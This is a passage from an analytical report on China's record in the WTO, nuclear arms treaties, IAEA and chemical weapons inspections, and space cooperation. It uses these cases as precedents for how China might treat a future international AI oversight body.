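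China also wanted to end Congress's annual review of its trade status. The United States already gave Chinese goods its ordinary low tariffs, known as most-favored-nation treatment, but only one year at a time. During each review, Congress debated the trade deficit and China's record on human rights, religious freedom and intellectual property. WTO rules would oblige the United States to make the low tariffs permanent, and Congress passed the necessary law in 2000.

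Outside pressure was also useful to the leaders, because state-owned companies were defending their monopolies and local officials profited from protecting them. When the ministries pleaded for more time, Cao refused and cited the example of color televisions. Foreign brands had taken most of the Chinese market when it first opened, but Chinese manufacturers drove them out within a few years. An American account in Time described Zhu as using accession to force reform and to make it last beyond his term, since foreign governments could enforce the commitments. Some of the most intrusive duties were therefore benefits for Zhu, though a leader who did not want those reforms would have seen the same duties as drawbacks.

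China's alternatives to joining were poor and probably getting worse. Zhu reportedly told Jiang that if China did not get in within a year, it would have to concede much more next time. Beijing was also determined that Taiwan should not enter first. (Taiwan joined three weeks after China, on January 1, 2002.) About 90 percent of China's trade was with WTO members, so it could not have founded a rival organization with enough customers to matter.

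In return, China got from its first day a full vote and, because the WTO normally decides by consensus, the power to block new rules. It could also sue any other member, including the United States, before the same judges and under the same procedures as everyone else. China gained status as well as trade, and Fewsmith thought Jiang could now claim that the world had recognized China as a great power.

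### What the protocol required

China's accession protocol, reproduced in the WTO's *Accession of the People's Republic of China* (2001), sets out the terms of its membership. Other countries that had joined since 1995 signed two pages of standard text. China's protocol has 11 pages of main text and nine annexes, and it makes 143 paragraphs of the working party's report binding. The fullest legal analysis is *"WTO-Plus" Obligations and Their Implications for the WTO Legal System* (2003) by Julia Ya Qin, a law professor at Wayne State University. Qin called duties that go beyond those of ordinary members "WTO-plus" obligations. She called some other clauses "WTO-minus" because they weakened protections that China would otherwise have had against its trading partners.

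| Clause | What it did | When it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-dumping, section 15(a) | Let importing countries disregard Chinese prices | One part in December 2016; the rest only when an importing country accepts that China is a market economy |
| Subsidies, section 15(b) | Let importing countries measure Chinese subsidies against prices abroad | No end date |
| Special safeguard, section 16 | Let any member restrict a surge of Chinese goods | December 2013 |
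| Review of China, section 18 | Nine reviews in ten years | 2011 |
| Export taxes, section 11.3 | Banned them on all but 84 products | No end date |
| Prices, section 9 | Required market prices for most goods and services | No end date |
| Investment, section 7.3 | Barred conditions such as technology transfer | No end date |

Dumping means selling abroad below a product's "normal value", which is usually its price at home. Suppose a Chinese company sells a bicycle part for $10 in China and $8 in Europe. Europe could impose a duty of up to $2, or 25 percent of the export price. Section 15(a) let European investigators ignore the $10 and use a price from a third country, unless the Chinese producers could clearly show that market conditions prevailed in their industry. If the part cost $12 in the third country, the maximum duty on the same $8 export would double to 50 percent.

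The special safeguard made it easier for other WTO members to restrict Chinese imports. Under ordinary WTO rules, a country that wants temporary relief from a surge of imports must show serious injury to its own industry and restrict the product from every source. Against China, it had to show only "market disruption", a lower standard, and could restrict Chinese goods alone. China could not retaliate until the restriction had lasted more than two years, or three in some cases. In 2009 the United States used the safeguard to put an extra duty of 35 percent on Chinese tires. China challenged the duty at the WTO and lost.

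The yearly review was the closest thing to an inspection in the protocol. The WTO reviews every member's trade policy, and would normally have reviewed a country with China's share of trade every four years. Instead, 16 WTO committees and then the General Council examined China annually for eight years and once more in year ten. Ordinary reviews are meant to improve understanding and cannot serve as a basis for enforcement, but these checked whether China was keeping its promises. The United States had insisted on them, but they turned out to be weak. During the first round, in 2002, China refused to give written answers to questions from the United States, the EU, Japan and Canada, arguing that the protocol did not require them. The General Council finished its review that December without a conclusion or a recommendation.

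The limit on export taxes was a short provision, but it hurt China's interests more than its length suggests. WTO members may generally tax their exports, and many developing countries do so to keep raw materials cheap for their own factories. China gave up this right for all but 84 products, and it accepted maximum rates on those. When it still taxed and restricted exports of nine raw materials, including bauxite, magnesium and zinc, the United States, the EU and Mexico brought a WTO case against it. China argued that it was conserving resources and protecting health, and the GATT allows exceptions for both.

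In 2012 the WTO's judges ruled that China could not use these exceptions to defend its export taxes, because section 11.3 did not refer to them. China could use them in an earlier case because the clause at issue preserved its "right to regulate trade". In *The Predicament of China's "WTO-Plus" Obligation to Eliminate Export Duties* (2012), Qin argued that the ruling had made China's promise on export taxes the most "sacred" obligation in the WTO system. She blamed China's inexperience for the loose drafting. Ukraine, which joined later, had the exceptions written into its own promise on export taxes. But the missing words did not decide China's case, since the first panel had found that China would have lost anyway because it had not imposed similar limits on Chinese users of the same materials.

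Nothing in the hundreds of pages explains why China needed special rules. Qin inferred that the reason was its size. China was already the sixth-largest trading nation, and other governments feared competition from its producers but wanted access to its customers. She accepted that an economy still leaving central planning needed some extra market commitments. She doubted that the yearly reviews were justified, because plenty of existing members had similar problems administering their trade laws. China did not need the investment rules to comply with WTO law. In her view, they served the major trading powers, which wanted to open the Chinese market further to foreign investment.

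A chapter titled *The WTO-Plus Obligations* argues that such terms do not create two classes of member, because every applicant negotiates individually and so ends up with different duties. Applicants do negotiate individually, and several other newcomers accepted a few extra duties, but that does not explain why China's were so extensive. In *The Conundrum of WTO Accession Protocols* (2014), Qin observed that the WTO, unlike other international organizations, can hold newcomers to stricter rules than its original members. That makes China's acceptance of the terms more striking, but it also means that few other bodies could make a comparable offer.

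### What followed

China's trade grew faster after it joined the WTO than supporters of the deal had promised. Forecasts at the time of the 1999 deal put its total trade at $600 billion in 2005, but it reached about $1.4 trillion. China's share of the world's goods exports has risen from 4.3 percent in 2001 to about 14 percent now, and in 2009 it passed Germany to become the largest exporter of goods. Membership does not explain all of this growth, since China was already growing quickly and American tariffs on its goods hardly changed in 2001. But it assured companies that those tariffs would not jump after a vote in Congress, which made it safer to build a factory in China for American customers.

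China's record of complying with rulings is better than its conduct in the South China Sea arbitration might suggest. In 2014 it lost a second case over export limits, this one on rare earths and two other metals, and it abolished the quotas and taxes within a year. It has since begun controlling rare earth exports again, through licenses that it defends on national security grounds. China had more trouble complying with a 2010 ruling on imported books, films and music. Qin wrote in an article on the case that complying would have required China to restructure its censorship system, which it was apparently not prepared to do. In 2012 it settled the film dispute with Washington by letting in more foreign films, and the censors kept their powers.

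The penalties for losing a WTO case are relatively light. A member that breaks the rules normally owes nothing for past harm if it changes its policy after the ruling. If it refuses, the winner may raise tariffs on its goods. China also expected to win some cases of its own. None of this was true of the dispute with the Philippines. China seems willing to accept foreign judges where a defeat costs money and it may win the next case, but much less willing where the ruling concerns territory or the Party's control of information.

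The dispute over anti-dumping left Beijing more aggrieved. Section 15(d) provided two ways for the special treatment to end. The whole of 15(a) would lapse for any importing country once China had shown, under that country's own law, that it was a market economy. Subparagraph (a)(ii) would expire after 15 years "in any event". Beijing took this to mean that from December 11, 2016, every importing country had to use Chinese prices in anti-dumping cases. Qin had taken much the same view in 2003, writing that the special anti-dumping provisions would expire after 15 years. But only subparagraph (a)(ii) was set to expire then, and the opening words of 15(a), which survived, still referred to methods not based on a strict comparison with Chinese prices.

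The EU and the United States did not change their treatment of China when China expected them to. On December 12, 2016, the day after the expiry, China started case DS516 against the EU. A WTO panel took up the case in 2017, according to the timeline in antidumping.vn's *European Union — Measures Related to Price Comparison Methodologies* (2016). In June 2019 China asked the panel to suspend its work. Agence Europe's *Beijing does not wish to conclude its dispute* interpreted this as a partial victory for the EU. According to Jagonews24, China had reportedly lost an interim ruling. China let the case lapse on June 15, 2020.

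China's legal argument was probably weaker than it believed. Even so, it had accepted 15 years of inferior treatment, expecting equality at the end, and then found that other governments could continue much of that treatment. The safeguard and the yearly reviews did end on schedule. Their clauses set a clear date for the whole arrangement to end, whether or not other governments agreed that China had earned it.

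Washington became disillusioned for different reasons. In January 2018 the US trade representative told Congress that the United States had been wrong to support China's entry on terms that had failed to secure an open, market-oriented economy. American officials complained mainly about subsidies, state-owned companies and pressure on foreign investors to hand over technology. The protocol has clauses on all three, none with an end date. These clauses were weak because informal pressure and state influence are harder to prove before a panel than an export tax, which is published in a tariff schedule.

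From 2018 the Trump administration largely bypassed the WTO and put tariffs directly on Chinese goods. A WTO panel ruled against those tariffs in September 2020. The United States appealed, but the WTO's Appellate Body had stopped functioning in December 2019 because Washington had blocked the appointment of new judges. The unresolved appeal has kept the ruling from taking effect. China had made concessions to gain equal standing in disputes, but the most powerful member was able to take away much of the value of that standing. An AI body would face the same kind of commitment problem.

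China has kept seeking entry to agreements whose rules other countries wrote. On September 16, 2021, it applied to join the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a trade pact among Pacific countries that Britain has since joined. The United States led the negotiations for the pact's predecessor, partly to keep China from writing the region's trade rules, but withdrew in 2017. The CPTPP goes further than the WTO on state-owned companies, labor rights and the free flow of data, so China appears to have volunteered for stricter terms than it accepted when it joined the WTO in 2001.

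Applying commits China to nothing, however, and it put China in the queue six days ahead of Taiwan. Existing CPTPP members must agree by consensus to admit anyone, so one doubtful government can keep China waiting. On November 27, 2026, the members set up accession groups for Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates and chose Britain to chair the Philippines' talks, according to Business Quarter's *Britain leads Philippine CPTPP accession talks* (2026). China applied before all three and appears to still be waiting. The members have never tested whether China would really accept their rules.

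In September 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced that China would not seek new special treatment as a developing country in current or future WTO negotiations. Beijing had fought for such treatment in 1999. In Xinhua's *China's decision not to seek new special treatment at WTO*, a Chinese envoy presented the decision as proof of commitment to the trading system. Fortune (2025) noted that it removed a point of contention with Washington. The concession was small. China kept its developing-country status and the privileges already in its protocol, and several negotiators told the journalist D. Ravi Kanth that the pledge might not matter much while few WTO negotiations were taking place. Still, China voluntarily gave up a material claim but kept the developing-country label, which suggests that the label has some value of its own.

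### Whether either side would repeat the bargain

Given the results, China should be glad it signed. It got the markets and the end of the annual vote, and the most visible of the unequal clauses expired within 12 years. Had Chinese leaders known all this in 1999, they would almost certainly still have joined, but they would have wanted a fixed end date for the whole anti-dumping clause and an explicit right to the general exceptions.

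China's leaders may not accept the same terms today. When China signed, it was the sixth-largest trader, had no realistic alternative and had a premier who wanted foreign governments to help him reform the economy. It is now the largest exporter and has much more to bargain with. Its leaders have also seen the United States disregard WTO rules after China made concessions to join. They would probably still accept inferior terms for a large and certain gain, but they have reason to doubt that Washington can promise one.

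A US government that regards the terms of China's 2001 entry as too weak would demand heavier duties, quicker enforcement and the freedom to act alone if China cheated. Beijing would expect lighter duties than last time, because it is stronger. Each side's experience of the WTO has therefore made it want better terms than the other would probably offer.

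## Nuclear treaties joined and refused

China accepted worse terms than other members in trade, but it did nearly the opposite in nuclear arms. It denounced the main treaty for more than two decades as a trick by the superpowers, then joined on better terms than all but four other countries. Since 2019 it has refused to negotiate limits on its arsenal with the United States and Russia. This record matters for AI partly because people who propose a global AI body often model it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), as OpenAI did in May 2026.

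### The "big fraud"

On July 25, 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater but left underground tests legal. The three had already carried out hundreds of tests above ground and knew how to test underground. China held its first test a little over a year later, in the atmosphere.

The Chinese government replied six days later with its own plan, summarized in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*. All countries would give up nuclear weapons completely. The first steps would include ending every kind of nuclear test, closing all military bases abroad, and creating a nuclear-free zone covering China, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States. Neither superpower would have agreed to this, so China risked nothing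 by making the offer and could oppose a popular treaty while claiming to want a stricter one. In September, Premier Zhou Enlai told visitors from Kenya that the three powers were trying to monopolize nuclear weapons and could use them to blackmail smaller countries, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Zhou Enlai's Discussion with a Kenyan African National Federation Delegation (Excerpt)* (1963).

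China tested its first bomb on October 16, 1964. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), issued the same day, called the test ban "a big fraud to fool the people of the world" and said China's aim was to break the nuclear monopoly. It stated the grievance about status plainly: "They have it and you don't, and so they are very haughty." It also promised that China would never use nuclear weapons first, which is still China's policy.

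These suspicions had some basis. In July 1963 President Kennedy had told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would help to limit or prevent China's nuclear development. China had also been a junior partner in nuclear weapons development before. The Soviet Union agreed in 1957 to share weapons technology, but by China's account it tore up the agreement in June 1959, and Chinese scientists had to finish the bomb without Soviet help.

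Beijing was equally critical of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968. The month before, Chinese state media had called it a "nuclear fraud" devised jointly by Washington and Moscow.

### Two classes of member

The Chinese complaint was accurate in one respect, because the NPT does divide its members into two classes. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualify. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must let the IAEA check all their civilian nuclear material. The five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone else and to negotiate "in good faith" toward disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline. Each of the five can also veto any amendment to the treaty.

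China tested its first nuclear device 26 months before the treaty's cut-off for nuclear-weapon states. India, which first tested in 1974, could join only by giving up its weapons, and it has never joined. If China had tested three years later, it would have faced the same choice.

So the treaty that China attacked had offered it privileged membership from the beginning, but China stayed out for 24 years. Privileged membership was apparently not enough by itself while Mao's government rejected the whole order that the superpowers were building and had little to gain from joining.

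### Why China joined

China's first gains were in civil nuclear power. It joined the IAEA on January 1, 1984, when it wanted to import nuclear power stations and foreign suppliers wanted assurances about how it would use them. That month, Premier Zhao Ziyang said at the White House that China did not engage in nuclear proliferation or help other countries develop nuclear weapons. The two governments signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1985. China has also ranked among the IAEA's senior members since it joined, holding one of the Board of Governors seats reserved for the members most advanced in nuclear technology.

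The NPT followed on March 9, 1992. Western governments had imposed sanctions on China after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, and Chinese leaders wanted to repair the country's reputation. They announced that they would join in August 1991, during a visit by Japan's prime minister, Toshiki Kaifu, the first leader of a G7 country to come to Beijing since the crackdown. France had also refused the treaty since 1968 but said in June 1991 that it would accept it. This left China as the only one of the five still holding out. (China then completed the formalities five months before France did.)

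Civil nuclear trade explains China's decision to join the NPT less well than its decision to join the IAEA. France agreed in 1986 to supply reactors for the Daya Bay power station near Hong Kong, when neither country belonged to the treaty. American companies had to wait until 1998, six years after China joined, for President Clinton to certify that Beijing was meeting Congress's conditions for nuclear trade. In *Reluctant Restraint* (2007), the political scientist Evan Medeiros credits American pressure and incentives with much of the wider change in China's export policies. That seems right for exports, but France's decision to join the NPT and Chinese leaders' wish to end their country's isolation fit the dates of China's accession better. The leaders' private reasons remain mostly unknown.

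Membership did not require China to dismantle or even declare any warheads. Its main obligation was to restrict its nuclear exports, and it was slow to do so. In 1995 a state-owned company sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets, which are parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. In May 1996, under threat of American sanctions, Beijing promised not to help any nuclear facility that the IAEA did not inspect.

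China joined the NPT under rules that other countries had written, but with privileged status. Its membership is therefore poor evidence that Beijing would accept a junior role, and better evidence that China's leaders can stop calling a system a fraud once they have a good place in it and something to gain. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin conclude historic summit* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping urged countries to adhere to the NPT at a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026.

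China has also used the NPT's two classes of members against a rival. In 2004 it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their controls on nuclear exports and decide by consensus. India asked to join in 2016, and China has blocked it ever since, arguing mainly that India has not signed the NPT.

### Inspection by invitation

The IAEA has much weaker powers in China than in a member without nuclear weapons, such as Japan, where inspectors must be able to account for all the nuclear material in civilian use. China instead has a "voluntary offer" agreement, in force since 1989. China gives the agency a list of civilian facilities, the agency chooses which to inspect, and China may take a facility off the list.

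The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) usually inspects only a few of the facilities China offers, because inspections are meant to detect secret diversion of nuclear material into bombs, which China is allowed to make openly. The other four nuclear-weapon states have similar arrangements. The United States and Britain made the first such offers in 1967 to reassure countries like West Germany and Japan that inspection would not put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. In 2002 China became the first nuclear-weapon state to bring into force an additional protocol, the IAEA's stricter standard. China's version mainly requires it to report on its nuclear dealings with countries that have no nuclear weapons.

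No foreign inspector has a right to enter a Chinese weapons plant. If China broke its agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the strongest remedy of the agency's Board of Governors would be to report China to the UN Security Council, where China has a veto.

China has accepted foreign inspectors on its soil under the Chemical Weapons Convention. By the end of 2024 it had received 701 inspections, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites, according to the Chinese government white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025). No other country has received as many. The number is high mostly because China has a large chemical industry. Many of the other 193 inspections were probably at places where the Japanese army abandoned chemical weapons during the Second World War, and China wants those weapons destroyed.

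China helped negotiate the Chemical Weapons Convention and was an original party. The convention bans chemical weapons for every member and applies the same inspection rules to American factories as to Chinese ones. This suggests that Beijing cares more about whether inspections are mutual than about how intrusive they are, at least where inspectors are unlikely to find anything of great military value.

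### The 1996 test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) forbids all nuclear explosions, including the underground ones that the 1963 treaty allowed. It applies the same rules to every member, but its effects were still unequal. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests by the time the treaty opened for signature in 1996, and China about 45, so a ban would preserve the American lead in test data.

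China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says China took part in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty talks from beginning to end, between January 1994 and August 1996. China was among the first to sign the treaty, in September 1996. It had wanted an exception for "peaceful" nuclear explosions but gave that up. In bargaining over inspections, it won a rule that 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council, more than a simple majority, must approve a visit to a suspected test site. China carried out its last announced test on July 29, 1996, and then declared a moratorium.

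Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, argues in *Social States* (2008) that China's decision to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) is hard to explain by material interest. The treaty limited China's ability to improve its warheads, and nobody paid China to sign or seriously threatened it. Johnston thinks Chinese leaders did not want China to be the country that spoiled a treaty most of the world supported. If so, the CTBT is among the best evidence that concern for status can lead China to join an agreement as well as to refuse one.

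Two facts make China's signing of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty a slightly weaker precedent. China delayed signing until it had finished a last series of tests, so the ban constrained it less than it would have in 1993, and it has never ratified the treaty. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify, including both China and the United States, and the US Senate voted against it in 1999. Beijing can therefore put off ratification and let Washington take much of the blame. In the 2025 white paper, 29 years after signing, China's State Council Information Office still described "domestic preparatory work" for the treaty.

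Since late 2016, China has let the treaty's organization certify six monitoring stations on its territory. The stations detect radioactive particles, seismic waves and very low-frequency sound. But American officials now accuse China of resuming nuclear tests. Officials from the two countries met quietly in 2026 to discuss the accusation, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

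### The missile group that said no

China followed the rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime and asked to join, but the members refused. The G7 countries founded this informal group in 1987 to limit exports of missiles and missile parts. Its strictest guidelines apply to missiles that can carry a 500-kilogram payload at least 300 kilometers.

China had no part in writing the guidelines. The United States sanctioned Chinese companies in 1991 over missile sales to Pakistan, and in 1992 Beijing promised to follow the guidelines if Washington lifted the sanctions. This left China worse off than a junior member, because it took on the duties without a vote or a place at the meetings. It kept the promise unevenly. In 2002 it published its own export control list, which closely resembled the group's, and in 2004 it applied to join.

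The group decides by consensus. Some members, above all the United States, doubted that Beijing controlled what its companies sold, and the application failed that October. China is still not a member. India joined in 2016, so it too could now block a Chinese application.

The doubts were reasonable given the exports, but the refusal removed one of China's main reasons to keep copying the group's rules. Beijing has since turned against groups of this kind. In 2021, over Western opposition, it sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution against undue restrictions on peaceful technology. The State Council Information Office complains in its white paper that "a handful of countries" hold back developing ones in the name of nonproliferation. In a chapter that covers AI, space and cyberspace, it rejects "discriminatory and exclusive" rules made by blocs of countries and insists that the UN should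 have the central role.

### Refusing three-way arms limits

From 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, negotiated limits on their nuclear arsenals without China. The last of these treaties, New START, held each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. In 2019 the first Trump administration began to insist that China join a successor, and Beijing refused. When American and Russian negotiators met in Vienna in June 2020, the Americans put Chinese flags in front of empty chairs and published a photograph. The next month Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, said China would be happy to join if the United States came down to China's level, but that he knew this would not happen.

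Beijing's case rests on the difference in stockpile size. By the usual outside estimates, in 2019 the United States had about 3,800 warheads in its military stockpile, Russia about 4,300 and China about 290, which made the American stockpile 13 times as large as China's. China now has about 620 warheads, more than double the 2019 number, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030 (Zhang 2026, *What Xi, Trump, and Putin Should Agree on in Shenzhen*). The other two stockpiles have hardly changed, so the American one is now about six times as large as China's.

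A treaty that froze arsenals at present levels, or cut them by equal percentages, would lock in China's inferiority. An equal ceiling would treat China as a peer, but unless it was very low, it would constrain only the United States and Russia and let China build up to it. Washington has little reason to offer that. The white paper says that the countries with the largest arsenals should first make "drastic and substantive" cuts, and that all nuclear-weapon states should join talks "when conditions are ripe", but it gives no number that would count as ripe.

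Inspection would also be riskier for China than for the others. A small arsenal survives a first strike partly because the attacker does not know exactly how large it is or where all of it is, and inspectors would reduce that uncertainty. China therefore prefers what the white paper calls transparency in "intentions and policies". It publishes its promise of no first use, which American planners cannot verify, but not its warhead numbers.

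China's argument that the arsenals are unequal has weakened as its own has grown. China may have sincerely objected to inferior limits, or, as a rising power, it may have wanted to finish building before accepting a limit. Either motive would have led it to refuse in 2019 and keep building, so it is hard to tell from the evidence which one it had. Golden Dome, the American missile defense project that would include interceptors in space, gives Beijing another reason to want more warheads.

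China held talks on nuclear arms control with the Biden administration in November 2023 but later declined to continue them, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement didn't require limits on weapons or inspections.

### What the Shenzhen meeting changed

New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement. On November 19 Xi, Trump and Putin met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen, the first meeting of the three countries' leaders. The joint text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four short points. In the last, the leaders repeated the old formula that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and said their countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing proliferation. The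 declaration does not mention numbers, inspection or a timetable.

In remarks that Xinhua released before the meeting, Xi repeated China's call for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons but left out its usual condition, that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before China will negotiate. The Arms Control Association noticed the omission, but China had not formally dropped the condition. Trump told Fox News the same morning that the Chinese had offered to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 warheads. If his account is accurate, Beijing has replaced an open-ended demand with a specific number. The cut would be large, but it would still leave the United States with nearly three times as many warheads as China has now.

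Other observers were less hopeful. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), called the outcome "useful but woefully insufficient" because the five nuclear-weapon states have held a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results. Feng (2026), in *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands*, argued before the summit that Beijing uses the promise of talks, and the threat to leave them, to win concessions on other issues. The way China ended the 2023 talks fits that pattern.

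It probably helped that China hosted the meeting as one of three equal parties and that the text placed no duty on it that the others did not share. The three also declared that the principle of state consent was "of paramount importance" and warned the International Criminal Court not to abuse its jurisdiction. The United States, which had earlier urged China to accept the South China Sea ruling, thus signed language on consent and jurisdiction that closely resembled China's own position.

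### The IAEA as a model for AI

The IAEA was founded differently from how a US-led AI body is planned, which makes it a weaker model for one than China's good standing in the agency suggests. The agency grew out of a speech by President Eisenhower in 1953, and the United States and seven friendly countries first drafted its statute. In 1956 they brought in the Soviet Union, the main rival, along with Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India, and the enlarged group revised the draft before a conference of 81 countries adopted it. China joined 27 years after the agency opened in 1957 and accepted rules it had not written, but those rules required very little of it.

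An AI inspectorate would have to ask much more of China than the IAEA does. The IAEA spends most of its effort making sure that countries without nuclear weapons don't get them. The dangerous work in AI happens at the companies that train frontier models, mostly in the United States and China. An agency that treated those two countries as the IAEA treats nuclear-weapon states would leave out nearly everything it was set up to check.

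| | IAEA in Japan | IAEA in China | AI inspectorate in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors check | All civilian nuclear material | Facilities that China offers | Training runs and frontier models |
| Who decides which sites | The agreement covers them all | China lists, the agency picks | The inspectorate, if the checks are to mean much |
| What they measure | Quantities of uranium and plutonium | The same | Computing power used, training methods, what a model can do |
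| Secrets at risk | Some commercial ones | Few | The core of a company's business, and possibly military uses |

Nuclear inspectors also have something easier to measure. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Inspectors can weigh, seal and film this material without knowing how to design a warhead. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip. An inspectorate could count the chips in large data centers and monitor their electricity use, but the count alone would not show what the chips were training. Better methods also let developers get the same result from fewer chips, so a chip threshold would go out of date. Someone can copy a finished model in minutes, and counting hardware does not help after that.

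Inspectors would therefore also need access to the models, and the IAEA never asks China for anything like this. The closest nuclear equivalent would be a demand to examine Chinese warhead designs. Even counting chips, which is less intrusive, would be a particular problem for China, because an honest inventory of its data centers would show Washington which export-controlled chips had got through. Beijing could hardly agree to it unless the United States first relaxed its controls or promised not to act on the results.

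The IAEA also offered its members something in return. Those without nuclear weapons got help with civilian nuclear power, and China got imported reactors and respectability. An AI body modeled on the agency would need a comparable reward. For China, the obvious one is access to advanced chips, which several of the American proposals would deny it.

Chemical weapons inspections are a closer precedent for AI inspections than nuclear ones are. They take place at working industrial sites, under rules that protect trade secrets and apply equally to every member. A routine visit to a plant that makes the less dangerous listed chemicals may last only 24 hours, and inspectors mostly compare what they see with what the company has declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention also allows a stronger measure, the challenge inspection, in which one member can demand a search of almost any site in another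 at short notice, but no government has ever used it. An AI inspectorate would probably need a similar power, since undeclared data centers are the most worrying kind, and China has never had to decide whether to admit a challenge inspection.

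## The space station, Galileo and ITER

An AI body that shared chips, models or research would resemble a joint engineering project more than an inspection agency. China has dealt with three large projects of this kind since 2000. The United States kept it out of the International Space Station (ISS). Europe admitted it to Galileo, a satellite navigation system, on junior terms, and the partnership broke down within a few years. China joined ITER, a fusion reactor under construction in France, on almost the same terms as the United States and is still a member.

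### Asking for a place on the space station

Chinese officials asked to join the ISS for several years, and the United States never let them in. So Tiangong, the Chinese space station, doesn't prove that Beijing would rather build its own institutions than join American ones, as commentators sometimes claim it does.

Before China first put an astronaut in orbit in October 2003, the defense analyst Theresa Hitchens said in The Space Review that "China wants to join the International Space Station." The article described the United States as cool to the idea. In April 2006 Luo Ge, vice administrator of China's space agency, told an audience in Washington that China had always been interested in the station but said, "We don't have the ticket yet," according to The Space Review's *China, competition, and cooperation*. Luo also complained to Michael Griffin, then head of NASA, that the United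 States had been much more open on his first visit in 1980, Space War reported.

China made its clearest request to join the space station in October 2007, during a Communist Party congress. Li Xueyong, a vice minister of science and technology, told reporters that China hoped to be the 17th partner in what he called a "US-led project", according to the translation in China Daily (2007). Beijing Review's *China Hopes to Join International Space Station Project* (2007) also quoted him as saying China "sincerely wants to cooperate with the United States" in space.

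Li was asking for junior membership. The station's 1998 treaty gives the United States the lead role in overall management, and the partners divide laboratory space and crew time roughly by contribution. Canada's share of the non-Russian part is 2.3 percent. China would have had to fit into these arrangements if it had joined when the station was half built. But China gave up nothing by asking, and nobody found out what terms it would have accepted. Its application to join the CPTPP trade pact is weak evidence for the same reason.

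American objections were partly about rivalry. At a hearing in March 2006, Representative Frank Wolf said the Chinese were "basically, fundamentally in competition with us". The Congressional Research Service's *China's Space Program* (2008) listed more specific concerns. Joint work might pass on technology with military uses, and it would lend prestige to a government with a poor record on human rights. The Chinese military also managed the crewed program, so NASA could not easily have worked with civilians alone.

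Griffin visited Beijing in September 2006 but called the trip a chance to get acquainted, and nothing followed. In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites in an unannounced weapons test that left thousands of pieces of debris in orbit. The test greatly strengthened the American case, and Li's request came only nine months later.

Some of the other partners were more welcoming. In 2010 the head of the European Space Agency, Jean-Jacques Dordain, said he would support bringing in China and South Korea if all the partners agreed. NASA responded to a similar report from Russia by saying nobody had invited China, according to Malik's *China Has Not Been Invited to Join International Space Station, NASA Says*.

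President Clinton brought Russia, a former enemy, into the space station in 1993, partly to encourage it to keep its promises on missile exports and partly to support it after the Soviet collapse (Congressional Research Service, 2006). China had made its own promise on missile exports the year before, so a similar bargain was at least conceivable. But Russia had years of experience running space stations and a new government that looked friendly, while China had little to offer and its government had sent the army against protesters in 1989.

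### What the Wolf Amendment forbids

Congress put much of this distance into law in April 2011. Wolf, who chaired the House subcommittee that funds NASA, added a clause to the *Department of Defense and Full-Year Continuing Appropriations Act, 2011* (2011), which funded the whole government. The clause bars NASA and the White House science office from spending money on any program or contract that involves working "bilaterally" with China or a Chinese-owned company. It also bars NASA from using its money to host official Chinese visitors at its facilities.

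Wolf's explanation, in SpaceRef's *Wolf*, was that the president's science adviser had spent 21 days in China on three trips in one year, and that Congress had learned very little about the agreements he made there. A House committee report that summer, quoted by The Washington Times (2011), said Chinese firms were "unsuitable partners" because of Chinese attempts to obtain information from American agencies and companies.

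The ban is narrower than many people assume. It applies to work done "bilaterally" with China, so it allows projects and meetings with several countries. When NASA managers barred Chinese researchers from an astronomy conference in California in 2013, Wolf himself objected that the law did not require this, and NASA let them register. Contractors may buy ordinary commercial goods from Chinese companies, according to Caltech's *Wolf Amendment For NASA Funding and Work With JPL*. UMBC's *NASA Restrictions on Funding Activities with China* explains that NASA grants can also support Chinese students and visiting researchers who have no current tie to a Chinese university.

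NASA can also clear a particular project with Congress in advance. It did so in 2023 so that scientists it funds could apply to study Moon rocks brought back by a Chinese probe. But Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment* describes cooperation as completely stalled in practice. Even harmless work suffered. Kulacki's *Wolf Usurps NASA Authority on International Cooperation* (2013) reports that NASA suspended a joint program, begun in 1997, to measure the Earth's shape and gravity, and announced its resumption only in late 2013.

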